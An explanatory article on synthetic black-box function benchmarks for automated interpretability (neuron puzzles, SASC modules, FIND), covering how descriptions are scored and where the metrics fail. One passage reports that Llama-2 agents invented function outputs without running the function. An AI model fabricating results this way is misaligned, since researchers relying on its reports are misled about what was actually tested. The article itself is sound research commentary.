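# Benchmarks of synthetic black-box functions for testing automated function description

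## Describing a function that can only be queried

Automated interpretability uses AI systems, usually large language models, to describe what the parts of a neural network compute. The descriptions may be short phrases ("responds to legal clauses") or small programs. A neural network learns its behaviour in training, so its developers can run it and read every number inside it without knowing what any of them is for. For small networks, people can slowly work some of this out by hand.

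Automated descriptions of a real network are hard to check because nobody has the correct answers to compare them with. Researchers have therefore begun to test description systems on artificial functions that they wrote themselves. A system may feed inputs to a function and look at the outputs, and must then state what the function does.

### Labels for the parts of a network

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of labelling methods, lists the parts of a model that researchers try to label. A neuron is a single unit that produces one number, its activation, for each token. An attention head is a larger component that relates one position in the text to others. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also train a second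 network, a sparse autoencoder, to extract cleaner patterns, called features, from the activations. A circuit is a group of these parts that carry out a task together.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and validating the descriptions. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* began the large-scale use of language models for the description step, because manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short explanation of what they had in common. A model then received only the explanation and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token. The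 explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them scored 0.8 or better, and the vast majority scored poorly. The researchers cautioned that even a high-scoring explanation may describe a correlation in the texts at hand and fail on other kinds of text. Later systems do more of the investigating. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), agents propose competing hypotheses about a feature and test them with prompts written for the purpose, which gave better explanations than labelling in one pass.

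### Why the labels are hard to check

Part of the difficulty is that labels depend on the texts used to produce them. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators gave the same direction in the model's activations very different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Strongly activating examples also tend to suggest a plausible story even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a label's plausibility is weak evidence that it is correct.

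Feldhus and Kopf point out that when a language model predicts activations from a label, a high score may mean that the label is good or only that the model is good at spotting patterns. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a simpler problem with a popular test called fuzzing. The scoring model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The software that prepared the passages put an average of 3.6 marks on those where the feature was inactive and 1.9 on those where it was active. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and only counts marks, using prior information about how many the inactive passages carry. Across 500 GPT-2 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen does not show that published rankings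 of features are wrong, but the absolute score on this test is poor evidence of a label's quality.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the GPT-4 explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron activated on all the strings that refer to the concept named in its explanation and on no others, and whether interfering with the neuron changed how the model handled that concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

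In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) used six published circuit analyses by human experts as the answer key for their system. The system looked competitive with the experts, but closer inspection revealed three problems with the comparison. The experts in one analysis had called an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", yet over 150 samples of ordinary text the previous token received the head's highest attention only 42% of the time. Two correct explanations can also differ in how abstract they are. Finally, the language model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could reproduce the best-known of the circuits from memory, down to the individual heads, so its agreement with the experts may not have come from experiments.

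All this lacks a *ground truth*, a known definition against which to score an answer. One way to get one is to build networks around known programs. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow such programs, and determined each component's role from the program. Their agents can look inside the network and intervene on it. A simpler approach is to use only a function, with no network.

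### The black-box description task

A function f takes an input x, which may be a number, a word or a longer text, and returns an output f(x). It is a *black-box function* if an observer can see its outputs for given inputs but not its definition. The people who build the test know the definition, which is the ground truth. The *interpreter* is the system under test, usually a language model, and it must work out what f does. Its *query budget* is the number of inputs it may try before it must answer. After n queries it has n pairs, (x₁, f(x₁)) up to (xₙ, f(xₙ)), plus any information in the instructions, such as the type of input that f accepts.

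Suppose f reverses a word, and the interpreter has seen that "lamp" gives "pmal" and "stone" gives "enots". It can answer in three forms:

- **A description in language:** "the function reverses the order of the letters".
- **Code:** a program that takes a string and returns it backwards.
- **Predictions on unseen inputs:** told that the next input is "garden", the interpreter replies "nedrag".

Testers score code by running it beside the true function on a set of inputs and comparing the outputs, which requires no judgement about wording. Code also forces the interpreter to be specific. The sentence about reversing letters leaves open whether "New York" becomes "kroY weN" or "weN kroY", but a program has to produce one or the other. However, a small mistake can make a program fail nearly every comparison even if the idea behind it was right.

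Predictions are the easiest answers to score, but they reveal less about whether the interpreter could state the rule, since it may continue a pattern correctly without being able to describe it. A person auditing a network would most like a description in language. Descriptions are harder to score because a human or another language model has to decide whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. This brings back some of the trouble with real labels, though the judge can at least compare the description with the ground truth.

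An interpreter can get input-output pairs in two ways. It can be given *exemplars*, which are inputs chosen in advance, together with the function's outputs. It can also choose its own inputs, and an interpreter that does this, reads the outputs and revises its hypothesis before answering is an *interpretability agent*. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) tested interpreters both ways on *FIND*, a suite of more than 2,000 function problems. They also tested a mixture, in which the agent starts from exemplars and then experiments further.

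Neither arrangement is better for every function. If a function returns a high value only for the names of sailing knots, an agent that starts with everyday words will get mostly values near zero and may run out of queries before it finds anything. The single exemplar "bowline" would give it a useful starting point. But a fixed set of exemplars doesn't let the interpreter test an idea that it forms halfway through. Gordon (2024), in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, describes an agent that tries "tree", "happiness" and "car" on an artificial neuron and gets the highest response from "car". The useful next inputs are planes and boats, which test whether the neuron responds to cars specifically or to transport in general, and nobody would know to try them before seeing the earlier outputs.

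Black-box description matters to interpretability because, as Schwettmann and colleagues observe, it is a step in almost every existing automated method and the only step in some. A neuron is a function from text to a number. OpenAI's procedure gave GPT-4 examples of a neuron's inputs and outputs, asked it to describe the function, and scored the description by the predictions made from it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agents also run their own queries. Haklay and colleagues' agent can intervene inside the network, but it also writes new prompts to test whether a head behaves the same way on them. If an interpreter cannot recover a simple rule from inputs and outputs, there is reason to doubt its description of a neuron whose rule nobody knows. Success on simple rules is weaker evidence that its descriptions of neurons are reliable, since a real network may compute something that no short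 rule captures.

### Why observations never settle the answer

Suppose an interpreter has three input-output pairs: (1, 3), (4, 6) and (10, 12). Both x + 2 and |x| + 2 fit them. The two rules agree on zero and every positive number, so querying 50, 51 and 1,000 would not help the interpreter tell them apart. Querying −5 would, because the first rule gives −3 and the second gives 7.

Suppose the answer is −3. That removes |x| + 2, but plenty of other rules remain. Consider

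g(x) = x + 2 + c(x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 10)(x + 5).

The product is zero at each of the four inputs tried so far, so g fits all the observations for any value of c. At any other input, g can differ from x + 2 by any amount, depending on c. With c = 1, for example, g(2) is 116 instead of 4. After another query, adding a factor to the product gives a new infinite family of functions that fit. Limiting the inputs to a finite list does not solve the problem in practice. If a function returns yes or no for each of 100 words and the interpreter has tried 20 of them, there are still 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) possible combinations of answers for the other 80, and each gives a different function that fits the observations.

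Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes its general form, in which any evidence that supports a theory may support a rival theory equally well. Scientists still choose between such theories, and W. V. O. Quine thought they did so by bringing to the evidence a preference for theories that are simple, familiar, broad in scope and fruitful.

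Probability theory makes the role of such preferences exact. Let P(h) be the interpreter's prior, the weight it gives to rule h before any query. If the outputs contain no random error, then after the queries each rule that contradicts a pair drops to zero, and each rule h that fits them all has the weight

P(h | data) = P(h) / (sum of P(h′) over all rules h′ that fit).

The denominator is the same for every rule that fits the data, so observations eliminate rules without changing the relative probabilities of those that remain. If "add 2" began a million times more probable than a particular g, it stays so for as long as both fit. An interpreter therefore does well when its expectations resemble those of the people who wrote the functions, and a language model trained on human text and code presumably shares many of them. These expectations can also mislead it. FIND deliberately includes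 some functions with exceptions, roughly like "add 2, except between 40 and 45, where the answer is 0", which would seem an unlikely guess after four observations that fit "add 2".

The query budget also limits how many candidate rules can be told apart. If every query has k possible outputs, n queries can distinguish at most kⁿ rules, so 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million at best. Reaching that maximum requires each query to split the remaining candidates evenly. A well-known psychology experiment, later tried on language models, showed that people do not naturally ask such questions.

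Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a rule. They could propose further triples, hear whether each one obeyed it, and announce the rule when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students were correct on their first announcement, after 8 triples on average. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing intervals of two", after fewer than 4 triples on average. A student testing that rule with 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 would hear yes both times. Proposing 6, 4, 2 would not help either, because the answer is no under both rules. A triple that the wrong rule forbids but the true rule allows, such as 1, 2, 3, would show that the wrong rule is incorrect.

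In their 1987 reanalysis of the task, Klayman and Ha called the students' habit of trying cases in which their hypothesis predicted a yes a "positive test strategy". This strategy can expose a guess that is broader than the true rule. If the rule had been "increasing intervals of two" and a student had guessed "any increasing numbers", testing 1, 5, 9 would have produced a no. The strategy fails when the guess is narrower than the rule, and the person guessing cannot know beforehand which situation applies. Wason's students could at least have chosen other triples. A labeller that receives only the texts on which a neuron fires most strongly cannot choose its cases, and because they are all positive, they cannot show that a label is too broad.

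## Neuron puzzles and synthetic text modules, the first test sets

In 2023 two groups introduced methods for labelling neurons and similar functions, and each made artificial cases to test its method. OpenAI wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" to accompany its GPT-4 procedure. Singh, Hsu and colleagues built 54 artificial functions to test a method called Summarize and Score (SASC), described in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (2023). In both sets the interpreter has to name the kind of text that makes the function return a high number. The published results come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and an early GPT-4, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

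### Nineteen invented neurons

For each real neuron in GPT-2, OpenAI gave GPT-4 the five excerpts, out of 60,000, that activated it most strongly, along with each token's activation. A puzzle is a similar record for an invented neuron, and the neuron's intended role is the ground truth. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the puzzles as artificial activation patterns that OpenAI made by hand to fit an interesting role for a neuron.

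Suppose the hidden role in a made-up puzzle, not one of the 19, is "the word after *not*". The first text is "She did not sleep and could not eat", with an activation of 10 on "sleep" and "eat" and 0 everywhere else. An interpreter that saw only this text might answer "basic bodily needs". A second text, "The clerk was not Danish", with an activation of 10 on "Danish", rules that answer out.

The interpreter sees the second text only if the puzzle's author includes it. A handmade record has no underlying function to return activations for new inputs, so the puzzles can test how well an interpreter reads exemplars but not how well it chooses its own. OpenAI also obtained a human baseline from one person, Rajan Troll. A human baseline is sensible for handmade puzzles because a model's wrong answer means less if people find the same puzzle ambiguous.

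Lee and colleagues used all 19 puzzles later that year to compare ways of presenting the evidence. OpenAI's original prompt lists every token beside its activation and uses an average of 2,338 tokens per neuron. Lee and colleagues' "Summary" prompt shows the text normally, then lists the tokens with the highest activations, and uses an average of 959. Three other prompts put brackets around the important tokens, and two of these also add a list or the activation values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote three explanations per puzzle with every prompt.

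Lee and colleagues scored the explanations with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists u and v is the cosine of the angle between them, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. With GPT-4, the average similarity to the true explanation was 0.8560 for the original prompt and 0.8657 for Summary. With GPT-3.5, it was 0.8418 for the original and 0.8495 for Summary, and the prompt that combined brackets with a list scored highest, at 0.8514.

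Lee and colleagues call these results "on the edge of statistical significance" because there are so few puzzles, but even that may overstate their significance. The averages have standard errors of 0.0042 to 0.0054. If the averages are independent, the GPT-4 gap of 0.0097 is about 1.3 to 1.6 times its standard error, below the usual threshold of 2. Comparing the prompts puzzle by puzzle might give a clearer result, since they were all tested on the same 19.

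The figures also don't show how many puzzles the models solved, because embedding similarities between short explanations tend to be high anyway. When GPT-3.5 used the Summary prompt on randomly chosen real neurons, most of which have no good explanation, its explanations had an average similarity of 0.8471 to the ones OpenAI had published. On the puzzles, where the reference was the correct answer, the same model and prompt scored 0.8495. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because two models describing the same texts may choose similar words even when both are wrong, but a score of 0.85 is clearly compatible with many wrong answers.

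The puzzles gave Lee and colleagues a reference that no model had written. On real neurons, a prompt could score well on similarity by leading GPT-3.5 to make the same mistakes as GPT-4. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the original prompt ranked last of the five on the puzzles, second in human ratings of real neurons, and first when a model predicted real activations from the explanations. It ranked first there partly because half the neurons had been chosen on the grounds that the original prompt already explained them fairly well. With GPT-4, the differences between prompts were not statistically significant in either the human ratings or the predicted activations, and 19 puzzles were too few to settle which prompt was best.

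### Functions that measure closeness to a hidden phrase

Singh and colleagues define a text module as any function that takes a text and returns a single number. Their synthetic modules are real functions that accept any input, unlike the puzzles. Each one has a hidden keyphrase k, such as "physics", "sarcasm" or "evacuation". If E(x) is the embedding of a text x, the module returns

f(x) = −‖E(x) − E(k)‖,

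the distance between the text and the keyphrase with a minus sign in front. The highest possible output is 0, and the output falls as the text moves away from the keyphrase in meaning. The module with the keyphrase "sports" should therefore return a higher number for "scored in overtime" than for "simmer the onions". Singh and colleagues checked the construction with five handwritten phrases per keyphrase, and the modules generally responded most strongly to their own phrases.

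The keyphrases come from 54 existing text datasets, each with a short description such as "is about physics" or "contains irony". Four keyphrases occur twice. For example, one dataset supports Hillary Clinton and another opposes her, but the keyphrase for both is "Hillary". Since the formula uses only the keyphrase, modules with the same keyphrase are the same function, so the set has only 50 different functions.

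### How SASC proposes and tests a description

SASC begins by splitting a collection of texts into all its distinct three-word sequences and running each one through the module. It takes the 50 sequences with the highest outputs, picks 30 at random, and asks a language model what they have in common. The random choice keeps the answer from depending too heavily on the very top sequences. In the main experiments, GPT-3 proposed five candidate descriptions per module.

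In the second step, GPT-3 writes 20 new texts for each candidate, ten that fit the description and ten that do not. SASC runs these through the module as well and computes

score = (average output on fitting texts − average output on other texts) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the module's outputs on the original collection. A score of 1 means that texts written to fit the description raised the output by one standard deviation. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

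SASC is more active than an interpreter that only reads exemplars, because it runs new inputs to test its candidate descriptions. But it never revises a candidate after seeing the results, so it is not an interpretability agent. It also makes far more queries than a model could make in a conversation. The second step needs only 100 queries, but the first needs one for every three-word sequence, and in a separate test with Wikipedia text, the descriptions kept improving until there were about 100,000 sequences.

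The score penalizes descriptions that are too broad more reliably than ones that are too narrow. If the keyphrase is "sports" and the candidate is "leisure activities", some of the ten texts written to fit the candidate will be about gardening or chess, which lowers their average output. If the candidate is "tennis", all ten will probably get high outputs, and the texts written to be unlike tennis will seldom mention other sports such as football, so the candidate can score very well. Wason's students kept hearing yes for the same reason, since examples that fit their narrow guesses also fit the broader rule.

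### Recovery with noise and with unrelated text

Singh and colleagues ran SASC in three settings, three times for each module. In the default setting, the three-word sequences came from the module's own dataset, so the physics module ranked phrases from texts about physics. In the restricted setting, they came from one of the 54 datasets, chosen at random. In the noisy setting, Singh and colleagues added a random number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3σ to every output in the first step. They also tested GPT-3's summaries without the scoring step.

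| Setting | Recovered by SASC | Recovered without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 88% | 75% |
| Restricted corpus | 67% | 54% |
| Noisy module | 68% | 46% |

For the "definition" module in the default setting, SASC produced "defining or explaining something", which counts as correct. In the same setting, a method that uses the module's gradients to construct strongly activating text recovered only 9% of the keyphrases, and a statistical topic model recovered only 11%. Replacing GPT-3 with the smaller open model LLaMA-2 in either step of SASC made little difference, and recovery was 87% or 85%.

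The default setting is a lenient test because almost any 30 phrases from a physics dataset would suggest "physics", even if the module had no part in choosing them. Singh and colleagues did not try summarising randomly chosen phrases from each dataset, so it's hard to say how much of the 88% depends on the module's outputs. The 67% with a restricted corpus is better evidence that SASC can identify a concept from the function itself, though a random dataset can still cover a closely related topic, since terrorism, crime and evacuation, for example, each have their own dataset.

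In the third setting, the module's own outputs have variance σ² and the noise has variance 9σ², so only a tenth of the variance in the noisy outputs comes from the text. If the noiseless outputs for 10,000 sequences follow a normal distribution, the top 50 lie on average about 2.9σ above the mean. Ranking by noisy output instead selects 50 sequences whose true outputs are on average only about 0.9σ above it, so GPT-3 has to find a theme in a list with many irrelevant phrases.

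Scoring the candidates raised recovery by 22 percentage points in the noisy setting and by 13 in each of the others. However, Singh and colleagues added noise only in the first step, so SASC tested its candidates on clean outputs. With the same noise in both steps, the difference between two averages of ten texts would have a random error of about 1.3σ, which is large compared with the average score of 1.77σ that SASC later achieved on components of BERT. The 68% therefore applies to a module that is noisy during the search and exact during the test, which would be unusual in practice.

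### What counted as a correct description

Singh and colleagues first marked the descriptions by searching them for certain words, then corrected the errors by hand, which they say were relatively rare. The word lists mostly check for the right topic. The "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" modules share one list, so "grammar" passes the first check for both. "Abortion" passes for both the pro-life and pro-choice datasets, and "sports" is enough for the "sports news" module. The marking was sometimes stricter, and "negative language and criticism" was counted as wrong for "derogatory". In a separate check, they used another embedding model to compare each description from the default setting with all the ground truths, and the closest was the right one in 81.5% of cases.

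Some of the answers marked wrong may also describe the function better than the keyphrase does. For the module whose keyphrase is "ungrammatical", SASC answered "language". The module measures closeness in meaning to "ungrammatical", and a well-written sentence about verb endings could easily be closer than a sentence full of mistakes. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a module may represent its keyphrase imperfectly. A formula defines the function exactly, but the keyphrase used as the answer key only approximates it.

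Singh and colleagues mainly used the modules to check SASC's own score before applying it where nobody knows the correct description. Descriptions with higher scores were more often correct, so the score is some guide to reliability. They then used SASC on BERT and on models that predict activity in small regions of the human brain from the words a person is hearing. For the BERT components that people had already labelled, SASC's description scored higher than the human label 61% of the time. That comparison favours SASC, because it selects its descriptions by the same score and the people who wrote the labels did not.

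Fifty-four modules are enough to show that the scoring step helps, but with standard errors of about four percentage points, they are too few to distinguish results in the restricted setting from those in the noisy one. Their lack of variety is a bigger limitation than their number. Every module uses the same formula with a different phrase, so none combines two concepts, makes an exception for some inputs, or depends on a word's position in the text. SASC would struggle with most of these functions since, according to Singh and colleagues, it describes only a module's strongest responses and misses patterns that depend on position or long context. Testing on the 54 modules could not have revealed those weaknesses.

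Schwettmann and colleagues' paper on FIND, from later in 2023, cites both methods and calls the evaluation of such systems at the time "limited and bespoke". FIND's synthetic neurons and factual relations also rely on hidden concepts, but the suite adds functions on numbers and strings, which have exact definitions and do not need a phrase as an answer key.

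## FIND's numeric functions, with noise and corrupted intervals

FIND, short for Function Interpretation and Description, contains 1,000 numeric functions, 1,000 functions on text strings and 275 synthetic neural modules. In each neural module, a language model stands in for a neuron or a larger component of a network. Schwettmann and colleagues, at MIT and Northeastern University, presented FIND in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. A generator makes the numeric and string functions by drawing from a library of simple functions, picking parameters at random and adding complications such as noise, so anyone with the code can produce more.

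Schwettmann and colleagues include numeric functions in FIND because neural networks do some arithmetic internally, though these functions look the least like anything in a language model. For example, researchers found that a small network trained on modular ("clock") arithmetic used trigonometry. Numeric functions also make it easy to hide an exception of a known size inside an otherwise simple rule.

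### How the agents worked

Each function is a separate Python script. The interpreter runs it by writing a command with the script's name and some inputs, and receives the outputs in the next message. The interpreter can send many inputs in one command and repeat inputs. A run ends when it gives its final description. The number of queries was limited only by the length of conversation each model could handle, about 8,000 tokens for GPT-4, 4,000 for GPT-3.5 and 2,000 for Llama-2.

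For numeric functions, FIND's instructions help the interpreter considerably by stating that it can test values between −128 and 128, that the output may be noisy, that the function may combine several operations, and that the function may behave differently in some interval. The interpreter must return a description in words, the bounds of any unusual interval, and Python code that approximates the function.

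The instructions also ask for a "good simple description" that explains "most of the function behavior". One of the paper's main findings is that the agents capture a function's overall behaviour but miss local details. An agent that took "most" literally would do the same, although the instructions do ask about intervals.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. These agents could run the hidden function but could not run their own code. GPT-4 queried the function in an average of 4.1 rounds, GPT-3.5 in 2.1 and each Llama-2 model in 1.4. The Llama-2 models often made up the function's outputs. In one run on a synthetic module, Llama-2 gave a value of 0.8 for "dog" without calling the function. The Llama-2 scores are therefore weak evidence about whether those models could infer a rule from real data.

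In the headline result, the best agent, which used GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, which Gordon reports as "almost half". Schwettmann and colleagues do not explain how they calculated this figure, and there is no obvious way to derive it from their table of results. Weighting GPT-4's scores by the number of functions in each category gives a failure rate of 42% if the string functions are scored on the descriptions in words, and 68% if they are scored on the code. The 48% figure is best read as a rough indication that the agent often failed.

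### Building a numeric function

The generator starts from an atomic function in a library that includes linear functions, absolute value, square root, reciprocal, sine waves, constants and ReLU, a function common in neural networks that returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. It draws any parameters the function needs, such as the period of a sine wave, and then a scale and a bias, which are whole numbers between −30 and 30. For example, sin(x) with scale 3 and bias 20 becomes 3 sin(x) + 20. Of the 1,000 numeric functions, 85% use one atomic function and 15% combine two.

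**Composition.** FIND's numeric "compositions" are sums or products of two functions, f(x) + g(x) or f(x) · g(x). Its string functions use composition in the usual mathematical sense, f(g(x)). The paper's numeric example is (ax + b) + |x|, a linear function plus an absolute value. To keep the results manageable, the generator takes both parts from a shorter list: linear, polynomial, step, ReLU, constant, ceiling, floor, rectangle and square wave.

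Some of these combinations can't be distinguished from a single function. Adding the constant 5 to 3x + 2 gives 3x + 7, and no set of queries could reveal that the generator used two functions. If it draws both parts freely from the nine types, about one composition in five includes a constant and is only a shifted or rescaled version of the other part. Scoring the code by its outputs avoids this problem, since 3x + 7 is correct however the generator produced it.

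For 15% of the functions, the interpreter receives f(x) + X, where X is random noise drawn from a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution. Repeating a query n times and averaging the outputs divides the random error by √n. If the noise has a mean of zero, the average gets arbitrarily close to f(x) with enough repeats.

Poisson noise is never negative, so averaging repeated outputs doesn't cancel it. If its mean is λ, the averaged outputs approach f(x) + λ, and λ looks like part of the function's bias. An interpreter could still separate λ from the bias, because the variance of Poisson noise is also λ, but it would first have to recognise the noise as Poisson. One clue is that repeated outputs for the same input differ by whole numbers. Schwettmann and colleagues intend the noise to test whether an interpreter can distinguish types of noise, but they report no score for this.

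**Corrupted intervals.** Another 15% of the functions have domain corruption. The generator draws a number *a* uniformly between −100 and 100, then selects the region above *a*, the region below *a*, or an interval from *a* to *b* whose length is drawn uniformly between 5 and 20. It replaces the function's values either inside or outside that region with new ones. These come from a normal distribution centred on µ, the function's average over its domain, with a spread parameter of only 0.01. On a graph, the corrupted part would look like a flat line, although the paper calls the values random.

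The average of |x| between −128 and 128 is 64. If the generator corrupts |x| from 30 to 45, an input of 35 gives about 64, while inputs of 29 and 46 still give 29 and 46. The corruption is easy to see because 64 is far from the usual values in that interval. Corrupting |x| from 60 to 68 would change no output by more than about 4, and corrupting a constant function would add only slight jitter.

When the corruption lies outside a finite interval, the original rule still applies to at most 20 of the 256 units the interpreter may explore. An observer would reasonably describe the flat part as the rule and the remaining piece of |x| as the exception.

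**Approximation.** The generator replaces a further 15% of the functions with small neural networks trained to imitate them, because real networks usually approximate a rule instead of following it exactly. Each network has two layers with ReLU and learns from 10,000 points between −100 and 100. The test range runs from −128 to 128, so 22% of it lies outside the training range. A ReLU network's graph is made of straight pieces and continues in a straight line beyond its outermost bend, even if the original function was a sine wave. An interpreter that correctly identifies the sine wave may therefore be wrong about the network's output at 120.

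Schwettmann and colleagues don't state whether the noisy, corrupted and approximated groups overlap. If they are separate and each is 15% of the full set, 400 of the 1,000 functions are atomic and have none of these complications.

### Scoring the code

The score for a numeric function depends only on the interpreter's code. If f is the FIND function and g is the code, the normalised mean-squared error is

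NMSE = E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²],

where E means the average over inputs from −128 to 128. A perfect program scores 0, and a program that always returns 0 scores 1. Schwettmann and colleagues count anything below 0.1 as a success. By that standard GPT-4 succeeded on 33% of the numeric functions, GPT-3.5 on 12%, the larger Llama-2 on 1% and the smaller one on none. The interpreter also has to state the bounds of any corrupted interval, but the paper reports no score for them. It lists that kind of check among the further tests that other researchers could run.

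These scores are for older models, and no results on FIND for models from 2025 or 2026 appear to have been published. MIT CSAIL, where most of FIND's authors worked, lists it as a 2023 publication with no later version. Three of the authors have since contributed to Haklay and colleagues' study of real circuits, in which an agent that designed its own experiments did about as well as the same model reading a fixed set of results in one pass.

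The paper prints one of GPT-4's numeric runs in full, and it is a good test of the 0.1 threshold. The hidden function is

f(x) = −4.5 tanh((2π/5.9)(x − 5.7)) + 5.2.

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. This function stays at 9.7 for low inputs, falls steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays at 0.7. GPT-4 sensibly began with inputs near the ends of the range and one in the middle, tried a few more, and then queried every whole number from −50 to 50. The outputs included 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. GPT-4 nevertheless concluded that the function falls between −6 and 0, and wrote code that drops from 9.7 to 0.7 over that interval.

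The midpoint of the fall in GPT-4's code is about 7.5 units too far left. At x = 0 the code returns 0.7, but in the agent's first batch of queries the function had returned 9.69995 for that input. GPT-4 had the data it needed but misread it. An agent that could run its code on the inputs it had already tried could easily have found the mistake.

The paper does not give a score for this answer, but the NMSE formula gives about 0.04, well within the passing range. The squared error is large only between about −4 and 6, and it is averaged over 256 units. By the same formula, a sharp step from 9.7 to 0.7 would pass if it were placed within 16 units of the correct position.

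The table applies the formula to this answer and to six invented cases. The calculations are not from the paper, and they assume that the test inputs cover the range evenly and that µ is the average over that range. For comparison, the last column divides the same error by the variance of f instead of its average square.

| True function | Submitted code | FIND's NMSE | Error divided by variance |
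|---|---|---|---|
| The tanh function above | GPT-4's answer | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| abs(x), but 64 from −10 to 10 | abs(x) | 0.047 | 0.25 |
| 64, but abs(x) from −10 to 10 | 64 | 0.072 | 1.08 |
| 3 sin(x) + 20 | 20 | 0.011 | 1.00 |
| x² plus a step of height 30 at zero | x² | 0.00001 | 0.00002 |
| x, but 0 from 100 to 120 | x | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| sin(x) | sin(1.01x) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, code that returns |x| everywhere passes despite a corrupted interval of the maximum length, 20. The position shown is the worst one for that code, so it passes wherever the interval lies. In the third row, the corruption is outside the interval, and a program that returns 64 for every input passes even though the generator started from the absolute value. If the corruption covers a whole half-line, so that |x| becomes 64 for every positive input, code that returns |x| scores 0.14 and fails.

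A missed interval can also cause a failure when the function's values there are far from its average. In the sixth row, where f(x) = x, code that ignores an interval of length 20 fails if the interval's centre is more than about 80 units from zero, and passes otherwise. The agent's score therefore depends partly on where the generator put the corruption.

The fourth row has a different cause. The denominator is the average of f(x)², which includes the function's constant offset, so a large bias makes every error look small. For a sine wave with scale a and bias b, a constant answer of b passes whenever |b| is more than about 2.1 times |a|. If the scale and bias are equally likely to be any whole number from −30 to 30, this happens for more than a fifth of the sine waves. Dividing by the variance instead would prevent this, because no constant could then score below 1. The answers in the second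 and third rows would also fail, and GPT-4's tanh answer would fall almost exactly on the threshold.

It would not help with the fifth row, where the square grows so large that the step hardly matters. When one part of a composed function dominates the average, the interpreter can pass without detecting the other part.

The threshold can also be too strict. An interpreter that recognises sin(x) but overestimates its frequency by 1% fails badly, because the two waves are more than a fifth of a cycle apart by the ends of the range. Most people would call "a sine wave with a period of about 6.2" a good description, and much better than describing 3 sin(x) + 20 as "always 20". The 33% for GPT-4 therefore probably includes some poor descriptions and excludes some good ones, and the published averages don't show which error is more common.

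Researchers who want the exact equation use much lower thresholds. *DIGEST* (2026), which tunes language models to find equations from data, counts an equation as recovered only if its NMSE on noiseless test points is below 10⁻¹². FIND could not use that threshold for its noisy functions, since an interpreter can only estimate their parameters. The threshold would be reasonable for the noiseless functions if the interpreter had software for fitting parameters.

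Noise widens the gap between predicting a function's outputs and knowing its rule. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tested a system that uses language models to discover scientific laws by experiment, adding increasing amounts of normally distributed noise to the measurements. On two of the three test sets, prediction error rose smoothly while the share of exactly correct laws fell in sudden steps. The paper's explanation is that moderate noise only makes the parameter estimates less precise, but beyond some level, rival formulas fit the available data equally well. NMSE measures prediction error, so an agent on FIND could pass in those conditions with the wrong kind of formula.

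### Finding a corrupted interval

Tamar Rott Shaham, one of FIND's two lead authors, told Gordon that the agents often overlook finer details, particularly where a function is noisy or irregular, and that this "likely stems from insufficient sampling in these areas". The tanh run shows that sampling is not the only difficulty. For short corrupted intervals, though, the amount of sampling an agent needs is easy to calculate.

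If an interval has length L and the interpreter picks n inputs at random between −128 and 128, the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − L/256)ⁿ.

With 50 queries, this probability is about 37% for an interval of length 5 and about 2% for one of length 20. These figures are again calculated from FIND's definitions, not taken from the paper's results. Random queries are also inefficient. Because a is between −100 and 100 and no finite interval is shorter than 5, the 40 inputs −95, −90, −85 and so on up to 100 are enough to hit every interval the generator can produce. GPT-4 sent 101 inputs in a single command in the tanh run, so it could easily have run a search like this.

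One query inside the interval may not be enough, because the interpreter has to notice that the output is unusual and then find both ends of the interval. If it queries inputs five units apart and finds one unusual output, the boundaries lie in the gaps on either side of that input. Seven more queries on each side, each halving the gap, would locate them to within 0.04. On a noisy function, the interpreter would also have to repeat the unusual query to check that the output was not caused by noise.

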